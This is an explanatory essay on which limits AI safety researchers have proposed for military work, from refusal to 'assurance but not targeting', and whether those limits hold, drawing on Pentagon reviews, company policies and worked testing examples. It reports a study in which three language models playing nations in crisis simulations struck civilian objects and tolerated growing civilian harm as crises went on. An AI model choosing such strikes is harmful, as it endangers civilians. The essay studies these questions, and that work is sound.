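# Limits on AI safety researchers' work with militaries: which have been proposed and whether they hold

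## What are safety researchers being asked to do, and which limits have they proposed?

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems reliable, aligned with the goals people intend for them, or hard to misuse. They work in companies, universities, institutes and governments. Their work is useful to militaries, which want software that behaves predictably in unfamiliar conditions, resists an enemy's attempts to fool it and does what the operator meant.

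A defence ministry or one of its contractors might ask a safety researcher to test whether an image classifier still works in fog. The technical work is much the same as for a self-driving car, except that this classifier sorts drone footage for officers who pick targets. The researcher can decline, accept the work as she would any other lawful job, or do only part of it. To do only part, she needs a limit, meaning a rule about which military work is acceptable. The argument over where to set that limit became public in 2018, when Google's staff protested over a drone programme.

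### What the request can be

Of the things safety researchers are asked to do, taking research funding is nominally the furthest from combat. In June 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US National Science Foundation invited universities into a joint programme. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme by arguing that private industry neglects many of the AI problems that matter most for national security because they have no immediate commercial application. The programme covers three subjects that are central to AI safety: interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and adversarial robustness (resisting inputs that someone has crafted to fool it). In August 2026 the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or published outcomes, so nobody can yet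 tell what the funding will produce. The forum post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* calls the programme a "crucial step" towards getting alignment research into "government and military applications".

Testing involves researchers more closely. They check whether a system does what its maker claims and look for the conditions in which it fails. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting this job, with outside researchers helping to write the benchmarks and thresholds and governments running the tests with their own personnel. One of the paper's lead writers teaches at the US Army War College.

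Researchers who advise the military explain to officers and officials what a model can and cannot do, without working on the system itself. Embedded researchers go further and work inside a military unit or laboratory. Military research can also be based in universities. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to place military AI research centres there, and they fear that the host departments will lose some of their say over publication, hiring and foreign partners.

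Another arrangement is model supply, in which a company licenses a model and the customer decides how to use it. Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon run its Gemini models inside classified networks. A safety researcher at such a company may never receive a military request, but her work still reaches the military.

The last form is building software or training models for a military function. Early in 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100m prize challenge for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms. SpaceX and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reportedly made pitches, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

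### The kill chain

Most of the proposed limits refer, openly or not, to the steps of an attack. Militaries call the sequence the kill chain.

1. Finding. Drones, satellites, radar or intercepted signals pick up something that might matter.
2. Identifying. An analyst or a program decides what it is: a tank, an ambulance, a farm vehicle. Project Maven, the programme over which Google's staff revolted, classified images in drone footage, which is work at this step.
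3. Tracking. Sensors follow the object as it moves.
4. Selecting. Someone chooses which of the identified objects to attack, and with what. Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has used in Gaza, automate target selection en masse, according to AI Now Institute's *Safety and War*.
5. Striking. A crew or a program releases the weapon and guides it in. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, completes this step alone once a person has selected the target, as Transformer describes it.
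6. Assessing. Analysts or software check what the strike hit, and the answer often starts the sequence again.

An error at the second step carries through to the fourth, where the officer sees a label and perhaps a score and has little chance to notice that the ambulance was mislabelled as a tank. A model can also have a large effect on a strike without running on or near the weapon. Transformer describes drones in which a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer makes the split-second judgement while everything else happens in a data centre.

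### Three terms, one of them in dispute

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks it was not specifically built for. Large language models such as Gemini, Claude and the models behind ChatGPT are examples. The same model can draft a supply memo and summarise an intelligence file on a person an officer is considering killing. AI Now Institute points out that standard arms controls are hard to apply when nothing separates the commercial model from the military one.

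A decision-support system is software that ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. How much the person really decides varies. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that "human-in-the-loop" once implied hands-on remote control and now often covers a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the system is doing or why. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made the same point in *Does AI Have a Role in Warfare?*, a letter he wrote as Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, using the example of website pop-ups that ask people to accept all cookies. Nearly everyone clicks yes, and people could do the same on a targeting screen that gives them little context and little time.

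US submissions to the United Nations define an autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. Critics object that this definition covers naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It certainly covers the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that circles until it detects a radar and then crashes into it. Another influential definition is much narrower, requiring a system to expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. In the 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that this definition excludes most of what armies now field. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons and prohibits neither, but calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

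The definition of "autonomous weapon" affects factual claims. Transformer wrote in March 2026 that no weapon in use in Ukraine was fully autonomous yet, because a person still acts somewhere along the kill chain. The 2024 paper describes a class of munitions that typically need no human control after launch. Both can be right, because Transformer's claim includes the person who launches the weapon, while the paper's covers only what happens after launch. A promise not to work on "autonomous weapons" therefore commits a researcher to very little without a definition of the term.

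### Refusing everything, accepting anything lawful

In 2018 about 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees signed a letter against Maven. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, and they asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). On 1 June that year Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter asking the chief executive to refuse all classified military work (Fortune, 2026), because AI systems "do make mistakes" (Daily Sabah, *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*).

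People can refuse military work to different degrees. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, offered four answers on military use of one's labour: having no concern, avoiding teams that directly supply a military contract, avoiding teams that may supply one indirectly, and not applying to any company with such contracts. The third answer is awkward for a safety researcher at a company that sells one general-purpose model to everybody, because any team that improves the model also helps supply the military contract.

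The opposite extreme is the "all lawful purposes" contract clause, which lets a military use a model for anything the law allows, with no further restriction by the supplier. According to Fortune, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to such terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that two US courts have since ruled in opposite directions on that designation, under two different statutes.

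The argument for deferring to governments is that they have the right to decide. OpenAI's principles for national security work say that protective uses of AI involve hard trade-offs, including the use of force, and that as long as governments are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law, "those decisions belong to them". This argument has weight because nobody elected the researchers. But it depends on the law having settled the question, and US policy forbids very little on autonomous weapons. OpenAI does not defer to governments completely. Its July 2026 statement lists contractual exclusions for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

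Commercial firms generally seem comfortable with few limits beyond the law. In the interviews for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), nobody named ethics as an absolute deal-breaker for working with the Pentagon. One interviewee would probably refuse to build things "of a uniquely military capability". These answers describe companies, whose researchers may think otherwise. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner describes campaigning for months inside the company to keep its AI out of killer robots and mass surveillance, though he did not ask it to drop all military customers.

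The best-known early argument against refusal came from Gregory Allen's *AI researchers should help with some military work*, published in Nature in 2018, three weeks after Google left Maven. Allen, who had led a study of AI for the US intelligence community, argued that militaries will adopt AI as surely as they adopted electricity, and that the transition carries ethical and technical risks. He argued that keeping the military "on the right side of ethical lines" takes input from talented researchers, including those at Google, so recusal creates "a great moral hazard". Economists use that phrase for people who take risks because others will bear the consequences. Allen seems to mean something similar, that researchers who refuse can keep a clear conscience while other people live with the worse system that results.

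Allen's argument assumes that military adoption of AI is inevitable and that researchers who take part can change what the military does. The first assumption looks safer now than it did in 2018. His comparison with electricity doesn't support the second, because electrical engineers did not obviously make armies more ethical. Allen also concedes, with the word "some" in his title, that there should be a limit.

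### Four limits in between

One proposed limit is **assurance but not targeting**. A researcher may supply evidence, from testing, analysis and independent review, that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use, but may not help choose what the system strikes. The rule is common in discussion and has no single author. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, came close to it in a 2018 white paper. It urged militaries to keep machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence roles, to use it for logistics and repair, and to fund open research on predictability and robustness. AI Now Institute has a stricter standard for assurance, under which evaluators must assess a specific use in a specific context. It finds no evidence that military AI could meet this standard on many of the questions that matter, so it favours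 a moratorium until someone produces that evidence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly calls for general-purpose models to meet the same assurance frameworks and risk thresholds as any other defence system.

Assurance is hard to separate from weapons development when a system's stated use is targeting, because a good test then helps improve the targeting system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that his company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make those weapons more reliable. That offer could be classed about equally well as assurance or as weapons development.

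**Defence but not offence.** This limit permits work that protects people, networks or territory and forbids work on attack. No single author proposed it. EFF argued for it in cybersecurity, asking governments to spend more on defence relative to offence, partly because any military AI will otherwise run on machines that an enemy can break into. Ng made a broader moral case, writing that authoritarian forces also have AI, so he saw little choice but to give democracies the tools to protect themselves. He disclosed that DARPA had funded his early work on deep learning. During the Iraq war he had also thought about computer vision for bomb-disposal robots, a clearly defensive use. But his letter does not exclude weapons, which a country under invasion also uses to protect itself.

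**One proposed limit is to do no work on nuclear command and control (NC3)**, which covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack and plans, orders and releases its own weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) call NC3 "the clearest red line" of all the military uses they consider. They want governments to explicitly ban AI from making launch decisions, whatever the human oversight. For AI that only advises on nuclear strategy, they would accept either a ban or tight technical constraints. These demands are addressed to governments, but a researcher who adopts the limit as a personal rule still has to decide whether it covers, for example, a classifier for early-warning satellite images.

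**Advice but not development.** Under this limit, researchers may explain, warn and brief, but may not build. The advice half comes from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that researchers who want change must do more than opt out, and should talk to policymakers and soldiers about what worries them and where AI falls short (Knight 2018, in MIT Technology Review). He was commenting on a pledge by more than 2,400 researchers not to build autonomous weapons, which is the source of the other half. Scharre himself does not ask researchers to give up building. The 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues does not specify where the limit should be, but asks universities and companies to declare publicly how much overlap between civilian and military research they will accept.

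### Three tests

A limit is stable if it keeps its meaning under pressure, such as money, a war, or a competitor signing a contract. It fails if its holder drops it, or if its wording stays the same but comes to permit more. The 2024 paper makes this second criticism of "human-in-the-loop". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner wrote that he wanted "AI ethics commitments to hold under pressure". The company had promised that its AI would never be used in weapons, and he resigned after his campaign to hold it to that promise failed.

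A limit is enforceable only if someone can both detect a breach and stop it. OpenAI has said that classifiers, automatic filters on the use of its models, will help it keep the Pentagon to the agreed terms. Transformer cites an unnamed person familiar with the negotiations who objects that a classifier could not tell whether a human had reviewed a strike decision, and that OpenAI could not use one to block anything the government had judged legal. If that person is right, the limit meets neither condition. A researcher can more easily enforce a limit on her own work, but only if she knows where that work will end up, and the 2025 paper warns that AI researchers are often unaware that their work may shape combat outcomes.

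A limit is meaningful if keeping it changes what happens. It isn't meaningful if the forbidden use goes ahead with the same model, or if someone else does the same work just as well and just as soon. A single researcher's refusal can therefore be stable and easy to enforce but have no effect. Google left Maven in 2018, and a 2025 survey by Simmons-Edler and colleagues lists the programme among the systems in deployment. That is some evidence that Google's refusal had no effect, but Maven might have arrived sooner or worked differently if Google had stayed. EFF thought in 2018 that the larger effect might come through the principles Google adopted after its employees revolted, which other technology companies could copy.

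## Can a researcher test military AI without helping it to choose targets?

The limit "assurance but not targeting" is harder to keep than it looks. A researcher who tests a system in the kill chain can't entirely avoid contributing to targeting, even if she only measures and reports how often it goes wrong and other people decide what to attack. Her test is useful only if someone acts on the report, and the system will then pick out different objects. She does have some control over how she contributes, and some ways of testing are much easier to defend than others.

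### What testers do

Suppose a contractor has built software that scans drone footage and flags anything it classifies as a military vehicle. This hypothetical software works much like Maven as described in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress.

Testing begins with someone writing down what the software must do, where, and how well. The specification might require it to work at dusk as well as by day, above towns as well as desert, and to miss at most 10% of targets. Testers then check whether the system meets the specification (verification) and, separately, whether it does its job where soldiers will use it, without unacceptable risk (validation). Software that meets a specification for the desert can still fail validation above a town.

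The requirements also set how many objects the software may wrongly flag, which is the decision that matters most to civilians. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk, thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide which ones society accepts. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West revive his argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. On Starr's principle, a tester may measure the rate of false flags but should not set the permitted rate. Starr himself went a little beyond estimating risks, since he recommended a ceiling for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people.

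Next the tester collects footage that the developers have not used for training, runs the software on it and counts how often the software misses a target or flags something that isn't one. She breaks the counts down by light, weather and terrain, because software that does well on average can still do very badly at dusk. She also red-teams the system. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, while AI companies use the word for probing a model for harmful outputs. With the drone software, it might mean disguising a lorry as a rocket launcher to see whether the software flags it.

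If the researcher then reports that the software mistakes tractors with raised loaders for rocket launchers, mostly at dusk, she helps the developers a great deal, because they know which pictures to collect before they retrain it. Reporting only that it flags 2% of non-targets doesn't help them much. After they retrain the software, she tests it again.

Someone also has to keep checking the software after the military fields it, because enemies change their camouflage and contractors issue updates. The best data for this come from comparing what the software flagged with what was actually on the ground. Some of these data come from strike assessments, the last step of the kill chain, so even a researcher who only monitors the software may end up working with the results of attacks.

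Good testing practice brings testers closer to design. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* covers a separate GAO report on weapons testing that compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and collect users' feedback throughout. GAO wants testers to stop being "reactive". It made 13 recommendations along these lines, and the Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five. A researcher who agreed to examine only the finished product would stay further from design, but she would be doing a worse job by GAO's standard.

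### One tester's report, in invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The software scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets, and detects 90 of those. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects, or 198. An analyst receives 288 flags, of which only 31% are correct. A tester reports that the software wrongly flags tractors, and the developers retrain it. It now flags only 0.5% of the non-targets, or about 50. The software still detects 90 targets, but it produces only about 140 flags in total, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) has risen to about 64%.

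The report has kept about 148 tractors, and whoever was driving them, off the analyst's list, but it has also made the software better at finding things to strike. An analyst who can check 100 flags in a shift used to pass on about 31 real targets and now passes on about 64. The tester can't protect the tractors without roughly doubling the analyst's output, because both effects come from the same drop in false flags. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology welcomes this overlap. "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI," he said in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

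The tester also cannot control what the military does with the improvement. A commander with better software might search four times the area.

| | Before the report | After the report | After the report, four times the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects scanned | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Lawful targets among them | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Lawful targets flagged | 90 | 90 | 360 |
| False flags | 198 | about 50 | 198 |
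| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | about 64% | about 64% |

Searching the larger area brings the number of false flags back to its original level and quadruples the number of targets found. Whether the tester has protected anyone depends on whether the commander would have searched that area anyway, which she probably can't find out. If so, the old software would have produced 792 false flags, and her report prevented 594 of them. If the commander searched more widely because the software had improved, her report prevented none.

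The same arithmetic shows why careful testing matters. Suppose the contractor had tested the original software on 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects. It would have flagged 4,500 of the targets and 100 of the other objects, a precision of about 98%. That figure would be accurate for the test, but it would badly mislead an officer in the field, where targets are rare and two flags in three are wrong. A tester who insists on realistic proportions, and who gives the result to the operators and not to the developers, lets the operators know how far to trust a flag without improving the software. This is about as close as anyone can get to testing target-finding software without helping to choose targets, but an officer who knows which flags to doubt will still choose targets better than one who doesn't.

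The difficulty is much smaller for software that plays no part in attacks. A researcher who tests a program that predicts when a helicopter needs a new gearbox is helping a military, but she isn't helping it choose targets.

### When a language model only summarises or ranks

A language model in a headquarters may never flag a vehicle. It summarizes reports and perhaps ranks them by importance. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offers one way to decide when such a tool has entered targeting. It starts from John Boyd's model of military decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Some decision-support systems gather and display battlefield data, which helps with observing and orienting. Others suggest courses of action, which affects the decision itself. Drinkall puts Maven in the second group, along with Thunderforge, a Pentagon project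 to draft operational plans with language models. He thinks that such systems reshape "the decision space".

On this view, targeting begins when the software starts to recommend. The distinction is useful but probably too lenient towards tools that only rank or summarise. If the analyst in the earlier example has 140 flags and time to check 40, the software's ranking determines which 100 nobody looks at. Summaries can have a similar effect that is harder to notice. For example, two sources in a file might call a man a fighter while a third reports that he sold his phone last month. A summary that leaves out the sale recommends nothing, but the officer who reads it may order a strike on whoever now carries the phone.

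A better test is whether the output affects which people or objects an officer considers attacking, or what she knows about them when she decides. By this test, the same model is usually outside targeting when it summarizes fuel reports and inside it when it summarizes intelligence on suspected fighters. The tester therefore needs to know what information the model will receive and who will read its output.

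Speed makes the problem worse. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on the tool in June. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that warning from a Washington hearing in September. A commander who receives several options within seconds still formally chooses one, but the software has determined what she can choose from, and her choice adds less when she has less time.

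Drinkall also built a test of how language models behave when they choose the targets. He had three off-the-shelf models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, act for nations in 90 simulations of crises across three regions. He counted how often the models struck civilian objects and "dual-use" ones, which serve both civilians and the military, and he used a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm they tolerated. Other researchers have used similar simulations to see whether models escalate conflicts.

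All three models struck civilian objects, with what Drinkall calls breach rates of 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on, with the mean casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These figures are weak evidence about any system now in service. The companies have since released newer models, and playing a nation in a game is a different task from advising a major. Drinkall warns that his results do not predict how versions adapted for military use would behave, and that strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer. The method is still useful, but it shows how hard it is to separate testing from targeting. Drinkall wants militaries to use such benchmarks before deployment, and he expects the benchmarks to guide fine-tuning, the further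 training that adjusts a finished model. In his simulations, Gemini 2.5 chose about a quarter as many civilian strikes as Llama 3.1. An army that picked Gemini for that reason would be using a safety benchmark to choose a model for targeting.

### What is known about Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Press reports say Anthropic's Claude was used in two US operations in 2026, in Venezuela and Iran. Drinkall's survey of US defence contracts supports a narrower claim, that Claude has been available since November 2024 to summarise intelligence and support decisions in a cloud for classified work, through Amazon's cloud business and the data-analysis company Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems that Drinkall describes as serving planning and targeting, among other functions. He lists the use of language models in Maven only as "inferred".

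The reports may well be right, but the contracts show only that officers could use Claude on classified material before either operation, not that they used it to choose targets. Officers might have used it to condense intercepts, rank sites for attack or write memos, which are very different uses under the test above.

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, discussed the company's agreement with the Pentagon in a personal post on the blog Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He thought there was never a real prospect of a cloud-based model powering a killer drone. He took more seriously the possibility that OpenAI's models would eventually help people select targets, "as is reportedly happening in Iran right now", though he didn't name the model in use there. He called such work "a very heavy burden" and wrote that OpenAI must not expand into it without "very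 extensive testing of safety and reliability".

Barak's condition is sensible but awkward for the testers. If OpenAI follows his advice, its safety researchers will help decide when its models are good enough to select targets, so testing would be the last step before targeting work begins. Barak also argues that safeguards against mass surveillance needn't be perfect, because surveillance only counts as mass surveillance if it happens on a large scale. That reasoning doesn't apply to targeting, where a single error can kill a family.

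### The human-judgement standard

Pentagon policy is meant to keep a person responsible for targeting decisions. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't list what the operator must know, so the military decides what counts as appropriate.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes a stronger but hedged claim, that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" this requirement. The organisation made the claim while urging governments in Geneva to strengthen a draft treaty that would ban and regulate autonomous weapons. In October, nine months after the memo, Daniels still referred to appropriate levels of human judgement as "the department's term", according to Military Times. That is some evidence that the standard survived, but an analyst's choice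 of words can't settle what is in force.

The evidence is better that the Pentagon has changed how it treats such standards. In GAO's account, the January strategy put speed first and called for an "AI first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs AI policy for the whole department, to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A standard as loosely worded as "appropriate levels" could keep its exact wording after that revision and still permit much more than before.

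Daniels also makes what may be the best argument for taking part in testing. He says people can exercise judgement over a military AI system only if they understand its limits, and that this understanding comes from development, testing and training. An officer who doesn't know that two in three of the system's flags are wrong isn't really judging when she approves one. If researchers refuse to measure the errors, she may well go on approving flags without knowing how often they are wrong.

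### Does AI safety testing make things worse?

That argument assumes the officer can learn something true about her situation from the tests. Khlaaf and West doubt that the tests AI companies run are good enough for this. They complain that "AI safety" has taken over the vocabulary of an older discipline, safety engineering, and stripped it of its meaning.

In safety engineering, a system is safe if the remaining risk is tolerable for a particular use in a particular place. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. Companies often evaluate general-purpose models on general tasks, such as solving puzzles, but Khlaaf and West argue that good scores on these tasks don't show how well a system built on the model would acquire targets.

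Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a defined environment. It shows that the system meets a target somebody has already set. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to set the target. A company that does this decides how much risk is acceptable and then certifies that it has met its own standard.

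Engineers often express such targets as Safety Integrity Levels, which state how often a protective function may fail when needed. At level 1, it may fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and at level 4 between 0.001% and 0.01%. If we treat leaving non-targets alone as the protective function of the imaginary drone software, its 2% error rate falls within level 1, and after the tester's report it reaches level 2. This is a loose use of the scale. Someone still has to decide whether level 2 is good enough for a system that helps to choose targets, and Khlaaf and West argue that no public process has done so.

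They fear that familiar words could mislead the officials responsible for risk into approving systems that "display only a veneer of safety". One of their examples is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group assigned to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. It looked at broad capabilities instead of applying established safety practice, and its work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, had warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Pentagon chose the looser kind of evaluation in this case, but the example doesn't show that an evaluation led anybody to field a system they would otherwise have held back.

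A defender of AI safety testing can reply that a weak test is worse than no test only if it leads the military to use a system it would otherwise hold back. If the military will field the system anyway, a patchy test that catches the tractors is better than none, and a researcher protects nobody by declining to run it. Hegseth has given some reason to think the military won't delay fielding. He said in a January speech that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

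The reply is logically sound, but even without formal approval, a test can lead to a system's use by making people less nervous about it. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", as GAO describes it, aims to speed up adoption by building trust and overcoming "uncertainty and hesitancy". Hesitancy may be all that keeps an unreliable system out of use, and a weak test that removes it does harm. The risk is probably greatest with officers who see only the headline score.

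Khlaaf and West undervalue broad, unscripted red-teaming. They stress that AI systems fail in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures, but a tester who checks only the listed requirements will tend to miss failures that nobody anticipated. Unscripted red-teaming is a poor basis for approving a weapon, but it is a decent way to find missing requirements.

### What the October 2026 review found

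For its October review, GAO asked officials in ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a summary of the review in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, mentions sensors that spot enemy drones for a planned infantry vehicle, target recognition on uncrewed vessels, and a network of AI agents that helps Marine units make decisions in combat. A safety researcher might well have to test systems like these.

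The Pentagon has had six tenets for responsible AI since 2021, including verification and monitoring. In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten officials about their AI projects. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets, EconoTimes reported. Six had identified operational risks. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Every component had taken at least one step towards proper governance, and some projects were at an early stage. GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the 378 AI uses the department has reported, a figure that is probably an undercount.

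Even with that caution, the answers suggest where a tester could have influence. If a project has no requirements on false flags, for example, she has no standard by which to fail it. She would have more influence if she joined early and got a limit on false flags written into the requirements, but then she would be helping to design a targeting system. Monitoring matters almost as much, because her results describe one version of the software in one set of conditions. If nobody monitors the software, officers may keep relying on those results long after both have changed.

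The Pentagon also has few people to receive her report. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April, Military Times reported. The council meant to share good practice across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but by 22 October it had done neither, according to KJZZ. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction", so if a tester finds that a project ignores them, the project has only disregarded advice.

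The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. GAO reports that under the January strategy, it means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. If a researcher had agreed in 2022 to do only "responsible AI" work for the Pentagon, that phrase would now cover removing suppliers' restrictions, so her limit would have changed even though its wording had not.

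### Who can stop a system

Suppose the rules require at least half of the drone software's flags to be right. An independent assessor with the power to block fielding finds that only 31% are right and blocks the software. The contractor retrains it, and it passes with 64%. A tester embedded in the programme, without that power, finds the same 31% and reports it, but her commander is in a hurry and fields the software anyway. Any repair comes in a later update, if at all.

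The independent assessor has contributed to targeting, because the contractor learned from her refusal what to fix, and the revised software finds targets more efficiently. But she prevented the use of the earlier version, which produced 198 false flags for every 10,000 objects, while the contractor fixed it. Her limit is also enforceable, since she can detect a breach and stop it.

The embedded tester also sees the system early, knows how its users behave and can argue about the requirements while they are still a draft. An outsider may see very little. AI Now Institute complains that corporate secrecy and military classification shield these systems from independent scrutiny, and a veto is of little use to someone who can't inspect the system. But the embedded tester tends to become a developer over a few months, because once she has found the tractor problem, she is the obvious person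 to help solve it. Barak mentions that OpenAI's agreement lets the company place its own engineers with the military. They will know the model better than any outsider, but they work for the company that sells it.

An assessor with a veto also faces pressure, mostly to lower the standard. She will find it easier to resist if someone else has set the standard publicly, as Starr wanted.

The Pentagon's arrangement is closer to the embedded kind. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is responsible both for developing and deploying AI across the department and for overseeing its responsible use. GAO notes that in August 2025 the department moved that office from the Deputy Secretary of Defense to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's job was to speed up adoption through rigorous testing, while also "streamlining"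 policy and regulatory barriers. People with that job may test systems very well, but they are badly placed to oppose deploying them.

A researcher could replace the limit "assurance but not targeting" with one that she can check. She would test a system only if someone other than its developer had set the pass mark and a failing result could hold up the system's use, and she would not set the pass mark or retrain the model herself. This limit permits some work on targeting software and rules out some harmless-sounding evaluations that serve only to reassure. But if the military will field the software whatever she finds, refusing to test it may mean that nobody catches its errors. A researcher who believes she is in that situation has a reasonable case for testing it anyway, provided that she gives the results to the people who use the system.

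The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command will probably need many such tests. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but if Congress doesn't pass it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The command may therefore begin work before any law settles who can hold back a weapon that fails its tests.

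## Can work on defensive systems be kept apart from offensive ones?

A researcher who can't test targeting software without improving it might adopt another of the proposed limits and work only on defence. That limit is workable for some narrow systems, such as a gun that can only shoot down incoming drones, but it is much less reliable for national missile shields. If she looks for flaws in software, the limit gives her almost no guidance unless she also controls who gets the results.

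### Three meanings of "defensive"

People call a weapon defensive because of what its design physically allows it to do. A concrete fort, for example, can't advance into another country. They call an operation defensive when troops are repelling an attack, whatever weapons they use, and a state's posture defensive when the state wants to keep what it has and arranges its forces accordingly.

A weapon can be defensive in one of these senses and offensive in another. In 1973 Egypt had anti-aircraft missiles that were defensive by design, because they could do nothing until an enemy aircraft came within range. Egypt used them to cover the troops who crossed the Suez Canal and attacked Israeli forces. That operation was offensive, and it would hardly have been possible without the missiles. Whether Egypt's posture was offensive is debatable, since it was trying to recover land that Israel had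 captured in 1967. An engineer who had improved the missiles' radar could truthfully have said that she worked only on air defence, even though her work supported an attack.

### Where the distinction comes from

Political scientists care about the distinction because many think it affects how often states fight. Robert Jervis set out the modern theory in a 1978 article that *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) calls foundational. He started from the security dilemma, in which, for example, a country that fears invasion buys tanks, and its neighbour, unsure why, buys tanks too. Both have spent a great deal and feel less safe, though neither wanted a war.

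Jervis thought two things could ease the security dilemma. The first is an offence-defence balance that favours defence, meaning that defending is easier than attacking. If $1 of defence cancels $3 of attacking forces, each country can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. The second is countries being able to tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A country that can protect itself with weapons that are useless for invasion can arm without frightening anybody, and a neighbour that buys tanks instead reveals that it has aggressive aims.

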